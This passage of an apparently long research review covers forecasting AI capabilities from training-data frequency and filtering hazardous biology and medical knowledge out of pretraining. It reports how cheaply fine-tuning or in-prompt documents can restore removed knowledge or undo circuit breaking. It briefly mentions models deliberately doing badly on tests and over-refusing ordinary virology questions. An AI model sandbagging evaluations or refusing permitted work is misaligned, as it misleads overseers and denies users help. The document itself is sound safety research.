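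This doesn't quite refute the original extrapolation, because the questions differ and Kandpal and colleagues required an exact match with an accepted answer, a stricter rule than today's graders use. They also varied only model size, and datasets have grown since, so a fact with 50 relevant documents in BLOOM's training data may have many more in a recent model's. The extrapolation may have been roughly right for larger BLOOM models trained on the same text, but it predicted the performance of later models poorly.

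Recent models may also store many facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the preceding text in the article. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four differently worded questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

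GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without first reasoning in writing. The gap between popular and obscure facts was a few percentage points for encoding but often more than 25 points for recall. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that written reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the better reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5 to 15 per cent of the facts they had not encoded.

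Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but all four to count as knowing it. Facts in Wikipedia are also unlikely to be among the rarest in a training set. Still, the result is a problem for forecasts based on frequency, because a better prompt or longer reasoning may let a model recall a fact it has already stored, without new data or parameters. A curve fitted to quick answers would not predict this improvement.

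Scores also change differently when models can search. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35 per cent on Google DeepMind's closed-book test and by 55 per cent on its search test. *CORTEX* (2026) compares closed-book and search scores on the same questions, each of which draws on two documents from different fields. On one type of question, GPT-5.4 had the best closed-book score, at 47.2 per cent. A single search raised models' scores by between 0.3 and 37.6 points. Repeated searching raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by another 24.9 points, to 63 per cent, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13.2 points.

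How often a fact appears in the training data can't explain swings like these, which depend on how well a model plans its searches. A forecast of closed-book recall may therefore place a capability years later than it arrives for a user whose model can find the missing documents.

### Why small models may give no warning

Developers often train small models first to predict how a large one will perform. Gu, Lyu and colleagues warn that these tests may provide little or no information about how well larger models will learn a subject that makes up a small share of the training data. In their biography experiments, a forecaster who had tested only models below the size at which performance jumped would have seen no improvement and predicted failure at every size.

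Even a short extrapolation can fail near a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues measured how long a 70-million-parameter model took to learn 40 per cent of the facts in the biographies it was trained on. They fitted curves to the results for training data that was at least 30 per cent biographies, and used them to predict the training time at lower percentages. At 25 per cent, the model needed more than 2.9 times as long as a power law predicted, and more than twice as long as an exponential curve predicted.

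They found similar jumps in a simple skill. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. They then trained models on a mixture of this collection and ordinary web text. The models again jumped from failing to succeeding once they were large enough or the collection made up enough of the mixture. So thresholds can also make forecasts of skills unreliable, at least for narrow skills with uniform examples.

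The threshold is easier to predict than the score. A developer could insert harmless facts at known frequencies into the training data of several small models, find the rarest facts that each one learns, and extrapolate the trend to larger models. Suppose a body of facts is 50 times too rare for a model with a billion parameters to learn. With the exponent of 1.15 that Gu, Lyu and colleagues measured, a model would need about 30 billion parameters to learn it. With the 1.28 that their theory predicted, it would need about 21 billion.

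The forecast is fairly precise, and scores on the rare facts themselves would provide no evidence for it, because every model below the threshold would score close to zero. But it assumes that the target facts are as easy to learn as the inserted ones and that the rest of the training data stays the same. It also requires a reliable count, which is hardest to get for rare facts.

### How often trends are straight

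Thresholds are one of several ways a trend can break. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues published for 46 tasks. Most forecasts of task scores start from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, because it falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Forecasters then assume that plotting the scores against a suitably transformed loss gives a straight line.

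Scores followed a nearly straight line on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before jumping. The last pattern is the most worrying for safety because the early results look reassuring.

Small changes in method also changed the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, moved up and down in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean trend in those of another group, which gave the models a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in the other group's, because the second set of models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 failures may therefore reflect a poor choice of models to compare. The 39 per cent describes one collection of tasks and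 isn't the probability that a new forecast will succeed.

A study of translation gives a better idea of when a trend holds. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained models on text in various languages, fine-tuned them at different points to translate, and fitted the formula

score = (log(*A* × *D*^α))^β

where *D* is the amount of pretraining data and *A*, α and β are constants. If β is 1, the score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, as in the log-linear relation, but with the size of the whole dataset in place of the frequency of one concept.

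The formula worked well when the pretraining data matched the task, for example when the data was half English and half French and the task was to translate from one to the other. When the data was all English, more pretraining sometimes lowered the translation scores, particularly if the model was fine-tuned on few translations. The loss on the translation task still improved, so a forecaster who looked only at the loss would have expected better translations.

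This favours counting relevant text over measuring the size of the dataset, but the resulting curve is still not easy to fit. Isik and colleagues suggest trying the formula once there are three measurements, but a curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through three points even if it is the wrong curve. A forecaster would need several more measurements before trusting the fit.

### Other ways to forecast

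Direct evaluation avoids most of these difficulties because it tests the capability itself. If a model combines common facts in a new way or finds a missing document through search, a well-designed trial will detect this but a frequency count won't. However, the developer must already have the model, or at least a partly trained version. Trials with people are also slow, and a model may refuse questions or deliberately do badly.

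Extrapolation from benchmarks uses the scores of earlier models to predict those of later ones. It needs no access to training data, and it captures the combined effect of more data, larger models and better training. But it can't separate these causes, so it gives little warning of when a trend will end. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, scores rose quickly from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview but barely rose after that. Changes in behaviour can also look like changes in knowledge. On Li's factual questions, Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5 per cent in version 4.6 to 67.6 in version 4.7 and 61.9 in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to the later versions refusing more often.

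Data attribution estimates which training documents contributed most to a model's answer. Kandpal and colleagues mention a 2022 attempt by Akyürek and colleagues to do this automatically for factual questions. Like direct evaluation, it needs a trained model, so it is better suited to explaining a capability than to predicting one. A forecaster could use it to test the recall premise. If a model's answers about a rare subject depended mostly on ordinary textbooks, specialised documents would be the wrong thing to count.

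Counting is useful because a developer can do it before training. It also takes little enough computation to repeat for each proposed dataset. A sharp rise in the count for some subject would be a good reason to test the new model on that subject first. The latest system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI base their conclusions about biological risk on tests and expert judgement, not on counts of training documents, though the companies may make such counts privately.

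### Rankings, sizes and dates

The most defensible use of frequency is to rank topics by how well a given model will handle them. Smith and colleagues found that in 37 of 38 models, quality rose with the number of papers on a topic, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, ranking topics by frequency at that correlation would put about 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking is more reliable when topics differ greatly in frequency and less reliable for very capable models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open model in the study, the correlation was only 0.02, probably because it did well on most topics whatever their frequency.

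A forecaster can also predict with some confidence that a larger model in the same family will recall rarer facts. Among the papers that models recalled correctly, the median number of citations fell by about 55 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters. However, this trend comes from only ten models and leaves about 40 per cent of the variation unexplained.

Estimates of the model size needed to learn a topic are weaker, though they may be useful to within about a factor of ten if the training data, model family and test stay similar. The errors are larger across model families. Smith and colleagues report that models of the same size but with different training can differ in quality by up to 0.23. On the fitted curve, raising Qwen3 8B's score of 0.05 by that much would take about 20 times as many parameters.

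Forecasting a date compounds all of these errors. Suppose a developer's largest model has a trillion parameters and this number doubles every year. By the formula, its models will reach a quality of 0.8 on a topic with 1,000 papers in 1.7 years, and 0.9 in 3.5 years. If an outsider has estimated the current size by Li's method, the uncertainty moves either date by up to 1.7 years in each direction. A twentyfold difference between families would move it by more than four years. The forecaster could defend nearly any date in the next ten years, and would still have to show that recalling references is relevant to the dangerous task.

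## How much a filter must remove

Pretraining data filtering removes selected text before training starts. A filter's recall is the share of the target material that it removes, and its precision is the share of the removed material that was target material. If *f* documents contain a concept and the filter has recall *r*, *f*(1 − *r*) of them remain. Any curve that relates frequency to performance can therefore also be used to predict how a filter will affect performance, and the curves for facts lead to three predictions.

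1. **Gradual loss.** If the log-linear relation holds, performance falls by the same number of points each time the filter cuts the remaining documents to a tenth.
2. **Sudden loss.** If there is a threshold frequency, performance changes little until the remaining documents fall below it, and then drops to whatever the model can manage without them. Larger models have lower thresholds, so a filter that works on a small model may fail on a large one.
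3. **Growing effect.** A filter can only take away what the unfiltered model would have learned, so its measured effect should grow with model size, at least at first.

### Ten points at a time

On the log-linear relation, the unfiltered model scores *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f* and the filtered model scores *a* + *b* log₁₀(*f*(1 − *r*)). The difference between them is

loss = *b* log₁₀(1 / (1 − *r*))

Take a concept with 10,000 relevant documents and a slope of ten points per tenfold increase, roughly what Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM-176B.

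| Filter recall | Documents left | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 10,000 | 55% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 52% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 99% | 100 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 25% |

This slope comes from trivia questions, and the slope for hazardous knowledge could be quite different. It also comes from comparing different facts in one model, not the same fact before and after deletion. If the true slope were half as steep, a filter with 99 per cent recall would lower the model's score by 10 points instead of 20.

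Whatever the slope, the last documents matter most. The filter must remove 9,000 documents for the first ten-point drop, 900 for the second, and only 90 for the third. Those 90 are also likely to be the hardest to find, since a filter with 99 per cent recall would miss them.

The number of points lost doesn't depend on a concept's original frequency, but the amount of knowledge left does. A filter with 99 per cent recall takes 20 points off the score for a concept whether it has 100,000 documents or 1,000, which leaves scores of 45 and 25 per cent respectively. To get both concepts down to ten documents, a developer would need 99.99 per cent recall for the common one and 99 per cent for the rare one. Deletion is therefore more promising if hazardous material is rare.

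Recall is also an average across topics, and the misses may cluster in a few of them. If a subject has ten equally large topics, a filter could catch everything in nine of them and 90 per cent of the tenth, for an overall recall of 99 per cent. On the tenth topic, the model would lose only ten points. O'Brien and colleagues faced a similar risk because their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, while the same knowledge can also appear in news articles, lectures and exams. They had a language model rewrite papers in those three formats and added the results to their labelled examples.

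The log-linear relation breaks down near zero documents, so filtering can reduce a capability only to what a model can do with no relevant documents, which may be well above guessing. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced some unsafe pictures after training on a pool from which a filter had removed every image it labelled unsafe. The paper attributes this to the generators combining elements of individually safe images. Unsafe images that the filter missed are another possible explanation, since about 1 per cent of the 7.85 million images in the pool were unsafe by majority vote, and 78,000 is still substantial on a logarithmic scale. However, the unsafe output persisted with a different filter, which makes this explanation less likely.

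### Crossing a threshold

With a threshold, a small difference in recall can decide whether a filter works. If a model needs 200 documents to learn a body of facts and the dataset has 10,000, a filter with 97 per cent recall leaves too many (300), while one with 99 per cent recall leaves too few (100). In general, the filter works if

*r* > 1 − (threshold / *f*)

In the biography experiments of Gu, Lyu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 40 per cent to near zero when each biography appeared a tenth less often. On the trivia line, removing a tenth of the documents would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point. A filter with a recall of only 10 per cent might have been enough to keep a model that close to its threshold from learning the biographies.

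The facts within a real subject vary widely in frequency, which can hide a threshold. Suppose the frequencies are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10 to 100,000 documents, and a model learns only facts that appear in at least 100. Without a filter, it learns three-quarters of the facts. With a filter that has 90 per cent recall it learns half, with 99 per cent a quarter, and with 99.9 per cent none. The average score falls by the same amount with each tenfold cut in the remaining documents, as the log-linear relation predicts, even though the model loses each individual fact abruptly at the threshold.

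To distinguish gradual from sudden loss, an experimenter would therefore need to test facts of similar frequency and train models with several filters that differ in recall. A single filter isn't enough, because a steep but gradual decline and a threshold could produce the same drop in score.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues measured a power law in which the threshold falls by a factor of about 14 for each tenfold increase in model parameters. Suppose again that the dataset has 10,000 relevant documents, and that a model with a billion parameters needs 1,000 of them.

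| Parameters | Threshold | Recall needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 1,000 documents | 90% |
| 10 billion | 71 documents | 99.3% |
| 100 billion | 5 documents | 99.95% |

A filter with 99 per cent recall leaves 100 documents. That is too few for the smallest model to learn the facts, but enough for the other two. A developer who tested the filter only on the smallest model would wrongly conclude that it also works for the larger ones.

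Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reach the same conclusion from research on malicious documents. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, a filter needs 97.5 per cent recall when the dataset has 10,000 documents on the subject. A dataset 20 times as large with the same mix would have 200,000, and the filter would need almost 99.9 per cent recall. The analogy is imperfect, because the documents a filter misses may have much less in common than an attacker's. But Shilov and colleagues also found that a filter meant to keep a small model from learning Spanish quickly became less effective when it missed even a few ordinary texts.

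### Small models have little to lose

When Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document, the model lost little accuracy on rare facts because its accuracy on them was already low. The same should be true of small models in general. If the unfiltered model already scores no better than guessing, even a perfect filter will not change its score.

This limits which models and tests an experimenter can use. Rathi and Radford used multiple-choice questions only on their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, because the smaller unfiltered ones did too badly to show whether filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50 per cent on the biology questions in WMDP, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. Removing all the model's knowledge of the subject might therefore lower its score by only four points if it could still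 use that trick. To reduce this problem, they also tested their models without the questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone.

The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references suggests how the effect might change with size. Suppose a filter with 99 per cent recall reduces a topic from 10,000 papers to 100.

| Parameters | Quality without filter | Quality with filter | Difference |
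|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 100 billion | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1 trillion | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 10 trillion | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The difference grows at first because larger unfiltered models learn more about the topic, so filtering can remove more. It shrinks once the filtered model can learn most of the topic from the remaining data. Rathi and Radford warn of a similar reversal, which they call U-shaped scaling, and recommend experiments with models of more than 7 billion parameters. A filter whose effect grows with size across small models could still fail on very large ones.

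The result also depends on how researchers measure the effect. Under this formula, the filtered model always does as well as an unfiltered model about a quarter of its size, even though the difference in quality rises and then falls as models grow. If an experiment found that this fraction shrank with scale, filtering would be becoming more effective in a way the formula doesn't predict.

### The price of high recall

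A typical filter scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the target material but also removes more of everything else. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives figures for a classifier that looks for medical documents in a collection of educational web pages. The last column applies the trivia slope.

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision | Predicted loss |
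|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 51% | 94% | 3 points |
| Best balance of recall and precision | 85% | about 72% | 8 points |
| Low | 99% | 45% | 20 points |

The precision in the middle row comes from the classifier's F1 score of 0.78, which combines precision and recall. The low cut-off more than doubles the predicted loss compared with the middle one, but it removes 20 per cent of all the text, and more than half of the documents it removes are not medical.

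These figures imply that about 9 per cent of the collection is medical. Explicitly hazardous material is presumably much rarer, and rarity lowers precision even if the filter is just as good at telling the two kinds of document apart. If *p* is the share of documents that are targets and *q* is the share of other documents that the filter removes by mistake,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *q*(1 − *p*))

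The table shows what happens in a collection of a million documents if the filter catches 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the rest.

| Target share | Targets removed | Other documents removed | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

Precision on a test set can be a poor guide to precision on a real corpus. The simplest filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removes any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. On a test set in which 36 per cent of the documents were targets, it had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. In the pretraining data, it removed 8.42 per cent of documents. If one in 1,000 of those documents was a target, the filter's precision there would have been about 1.2 per cent, which means it removed about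 85 other documents for each target it caught.

The true share of targets is unknown but can be roughly estimated. O'Brien and colleagues ran a more careful classifier on the flagged documents, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it removed 0.94 per cent of all pretraining documents. If that is close to the true share, the word list's precision was about 11 per cent.

These errors are hard to avoid because the list includes terms that are common in ordinary medicine and biology, such as "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics". O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in target papers. General biology probably outnumbers the target material by much more on the web, so the same term would be weaker evidence there that a document is target material.

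The wrongly removed documents come mostly from neighbouring subjects, so removing 8 per cent of a corpus could remove a large part of its biology text. But because the curve is logarithmic, the harm to those subjects is limited. On the trivia slope, deleting half of the documents about a harmless biological concept lowers the score by three points, while deleting 98 per cent of the target documents lowers it by about 17. Rathi and Radford make a similar case for favouring recall over precision. An aggressive filter can remove nearly all the target text and still leave enough neighbouring text for a large model to learn from, although they found that it lowers performance in all areas.

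Filtering can do more collateral damage if learning has a threshold. If a model needs 100 documents to learn a fact, cutting a harmless fact's coverage from 150 documents to 75 would prevent the model from learning it at all. Aggressive filtering would then do the most damage to rare but legitimate specialist knowledge.

A second check on the flagged documents improves precision but lowers recall. If a reviewing classifier wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the targets that the word list had caught, overall recall would fall from 98 to 93 per cent, and the predicted loss would fall from 17 points to 12.

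Developers can also remove passages instead of whole documents. If 100 words of a 2,000-word article concern the target subject, deleting the article also discards the other 1,900. Removing only the passage avoids this, but the filter has to classify individual words in context. "Virus", for example, could refer to an infection or to malicious software.

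## Filtering experiments in language models

Researchers can measure the effect of removing target material from training data by training two models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Three groups published such experiments between August 2025 and February 2026. Two filtered out knowledge related to weapons and measured the effect with WMDP, and the third filtered out medical knowledge.

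### Weapons-related knowledge

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document in the pretraining data for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a cut-off. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered model 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the score above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general knowledge, code, prose and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

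The drop is much larger than the margin of error, which was 0.4 points for each score, but it is weak evidence of how good the filter was. The unfiltered model scored so low that even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only about nine points. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report how much text they removed. They also chose this cut-off after trying several, which tends to inflate the result.

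Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful text, using test documents that a language model had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with suitable instructions, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. When they added Sonnet as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the WMDP questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. The second check may also have lowered recall.

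O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect in models that would have been more capable without filtering. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first stage of training used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the second used 50 billion tokens that included many scientific papers and worked exercises. The strong filter used only the word list, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the first stage and 9.36 per cent in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half of them.

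| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Guessing gives 25 per cent on each of these tests. The fourth test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model never compares the options. The filtered models scored at chance on this test, but they still did better than guessing when they were shown the options together.

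Filtering lowered scores on the guessable questions by 24 and 17 points, so answering them apparently took some knowledge of biology as well as test-taking tricks. Leaving these questions out may therefore understate what the filters removed. O'Brien and colleagues also checked that the filtered models weren't just unused to multiple-choice tests. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each, so the gap between them stayed as wide as before.

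Filtering reduced the models' general knowledge only slightly, even though most of the documents that the word list removed were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But for the weak filter, they replaced deleted documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, which kept ordinary science in the training data. Small differences between the models may also be noise. For example, the weak filter raised the score on a reading test by seven points, and there is no clear reason why removing virology documents would improve reading.

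### Tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Their filter was meant to lower performance in medicine (the forget domain) but not in biology and other subjects (the retain domains).

One study compared deleting whole documents with filtering single tokens. A classifier read each token in context and decided whether it was medical. The study tested two kinds of token filtering, neither of which trained the model to predict medical tokens. Masking left those tokens in the text for the model to read, while removal replaced each one with a placeholder. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. It therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still missed medical phrases in other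 documents.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by that of an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. The amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million, so the exact figure may depend on extrapolating the curve.

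On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly but had no effect on subjects less related to medicine. On ordinary health questions from people, token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a document-filtered model gave a muddled answer about contaminated food, and a model trained with masking listed "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

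### Recall, thresholds and model size

If the log-linear relation holds, the last few examples a filter misses should matter most. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier errors by randomly flipping some token labels between medical and non-medical. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Raising the error rate slightly above that made the filter much less effective, but further increases mattered less and less. This diminishing effect followed a power law, much as the log-linear relation would suggest. However, the random flips created false alarms as well as misses, and a real filter's misses tend to cluster in particular topics.

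Starting the filter late had a similar effect. When Rathi and Radford left the filter off for the first 40 per cent of training, it became about a tenth as effective. A model trained this way reads 40 per cent of the medical text before filtering begins, so it sees at least as much as it would if a filter with 60 per cent recall had run throughout. At ten points per tenfold increase in medical text, a filter with that recall would lower a score by four points, compared with 20 points at 99 per cent recall.

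The results of O'Brien and colleagues also fit the log-linear relation, perhaps by luck. At the same slope, filtering with their word list, which has a recall of 98 per cent, would lower the share of facts a model knows by about 17 points. On a four-option test, where a model guesses a quarter of the remaining answers correctly, the score would fall by about 13 points, close to the measured fall of 12.9. But the slope comes from trivia questions and a much larger model, and the relation can't explain scores that have already reached chance.

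These experiments also don't show whether there is a threshold frequency. A model would be expected to score at chance whether the filter had pushed the material below a threshold or performance had declined gradually to that level. Rathi and Radford varied their classifier's cut-off and saw gradual changes, but only in averages across all of medicine, which could hide a threshold for each fact.

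The prediction about model size was more accurate. Document and token filtering both became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, and by more than the curve for scholarly references implies. On that curve, a filtered model matches an unfiltered model that is a fixed fraction of its size, but in these experiments the fraction shrank as the models grew.

Li estimates that GPT-5.5 is about 2,600 times as large as a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, gives a reason to doubt that the trend continues to that scale. Mohri studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that large models with enough compute did best with no filter, because they could extract useful information from very noisy data. This supports Rathi and Radford's warning about what very large models might learn from text that a filter misses.

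Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects in which safety-trained models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers after toxic and other harmful text had been removed from their training data. They suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas rudeness doesn't depend on any particular knowledge.

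### Information supplied in the prompt

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

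This was an easy reading test because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract, and they always supplied the right abstract. A model that has to find twenty papers, notice that two of them disagree and work out a plan may need background knowledge that filtering removed. The small gap that remained even with the abstract suggests that such knowledge helps. Nobody has reported the size of the gap on a long research task, which is what matters now that models routinely do their own searches.

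O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, so can the user, which means the model adds less. This reply is strongest for a single fact and weaker when a novice would not know what to search for or could not understand the result, because a capable model can help with both. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give monitoring software more text in which to detect misuse.

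A second safeguard, circuit breaking, can partly close the gap. It uses later training to disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models trained this way did badly on the biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further on the subject and supplied the abstract.

A model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage when it runs on its developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive biology out of the training data and put it in a database that only trusted users can consult.

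### What recovery costs

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a filter's protection depends on how much training it takes to restore what filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of papers from the filtered subject. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

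The researchers call this resistance rather than robustness because they expect that enough good data would overcome any filter. Their attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would have cost about $140 at the $4 per GPU-hour that *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) assumes. Based on the number of operations, an efficient setup could do it for about $40. Training the original model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or $62,000 at the same price.

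A partial recovery costs roughly $100 or less in computing if the attacker already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data is the real obstacle. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they think collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. They also say that little is known about how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result.

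Other experiments, using a different measure, found far lower costs for undoing the filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. They then trained the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the largest model, this took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the computing would cost less than a cent.

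The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on about 3,000 times as much text and still answered fewer questions correctly than the unfiltered model. The comparison is loose, since their models were also larger and the subject was different. But measuring recovery by text prediction probably understates how much training a model needs to recover knowledge.

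Larger filtered models start further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but they catch up quickly with further training. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering didn't rise with model size, and was 130,000 for the smallest model and 100,000 for the largest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training as a proportion of their original training.

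A model that still has the relevant knowledge can also recover slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examined the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. Rewriting some of the unfiltered model's parameters in a mathematically equivalent form left its answers unchanged, but made it improve more slowly than a filtered model during one kind of further training. The speed of recovery therefore depends partly on the form of a model's parameters. The result applies only to particular training runs, and it doesn't affect the filtered models' scores from before further training.

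### Alternatives to deletion

Glarou and Jaggi developed DETER, a method that makes use of the deleted text. After every 50 steps of normal training on filtered data, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. The table gives the number of tokens, in thousands, that each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The model in the unlearning column is the document-filtered model with unlearning applied after pretraining.

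| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | DETER |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1.03 billion | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

DETER multiplied the training needed for recovery by about 20 in the largest model, and its advantage grew with model size. In that model, it reduced biology performance slightly more than document filtering alone did. The improvement matters mostly as a trend, since training a model this small on two million tokens would still cost only about four cents. After longer training, the DETER and token-filtered models performed about the same on medical questions, as opposed to medical text.

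Another approach lets a model learn the hazardous material but tries to confine it to one part of the network. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Shilov and colleagues developed further, text labelled as hazardous updates only a designated set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. According to Rathi and Radford, the method is attractive because it could tolerate labelling mistakes. Once part of the network specialises in the subject, the model may route unlabelled examples there too. A conventional filter cannot compensate for a document it missed.

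In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) keep hazardous knowledge in the model and control when the model uses it. They trained existing models on biology papers with a special marker before each hazardous sentence, then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse when it was absent. Users never get the marker. In a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The average on three sets of general questions fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent.

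This protects only models that stay on the developer's servers, because the knowledge remains in the parameters. Lee and colleagues argue that the knowledge is useful there, since a model that understands a hazardous question can tell it from a harmless one. They trained one model to refuse without the marked answers, and it rejected 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for the model trained with them. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively (rank correlation 0.54).

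Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary requests. But recognising medicine as a whole is easier than distinguishing between medical topics, and their token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model may therefore be able to refuse an entire subject it knows little about, though knowledge helps it to refuse only part of a subject.

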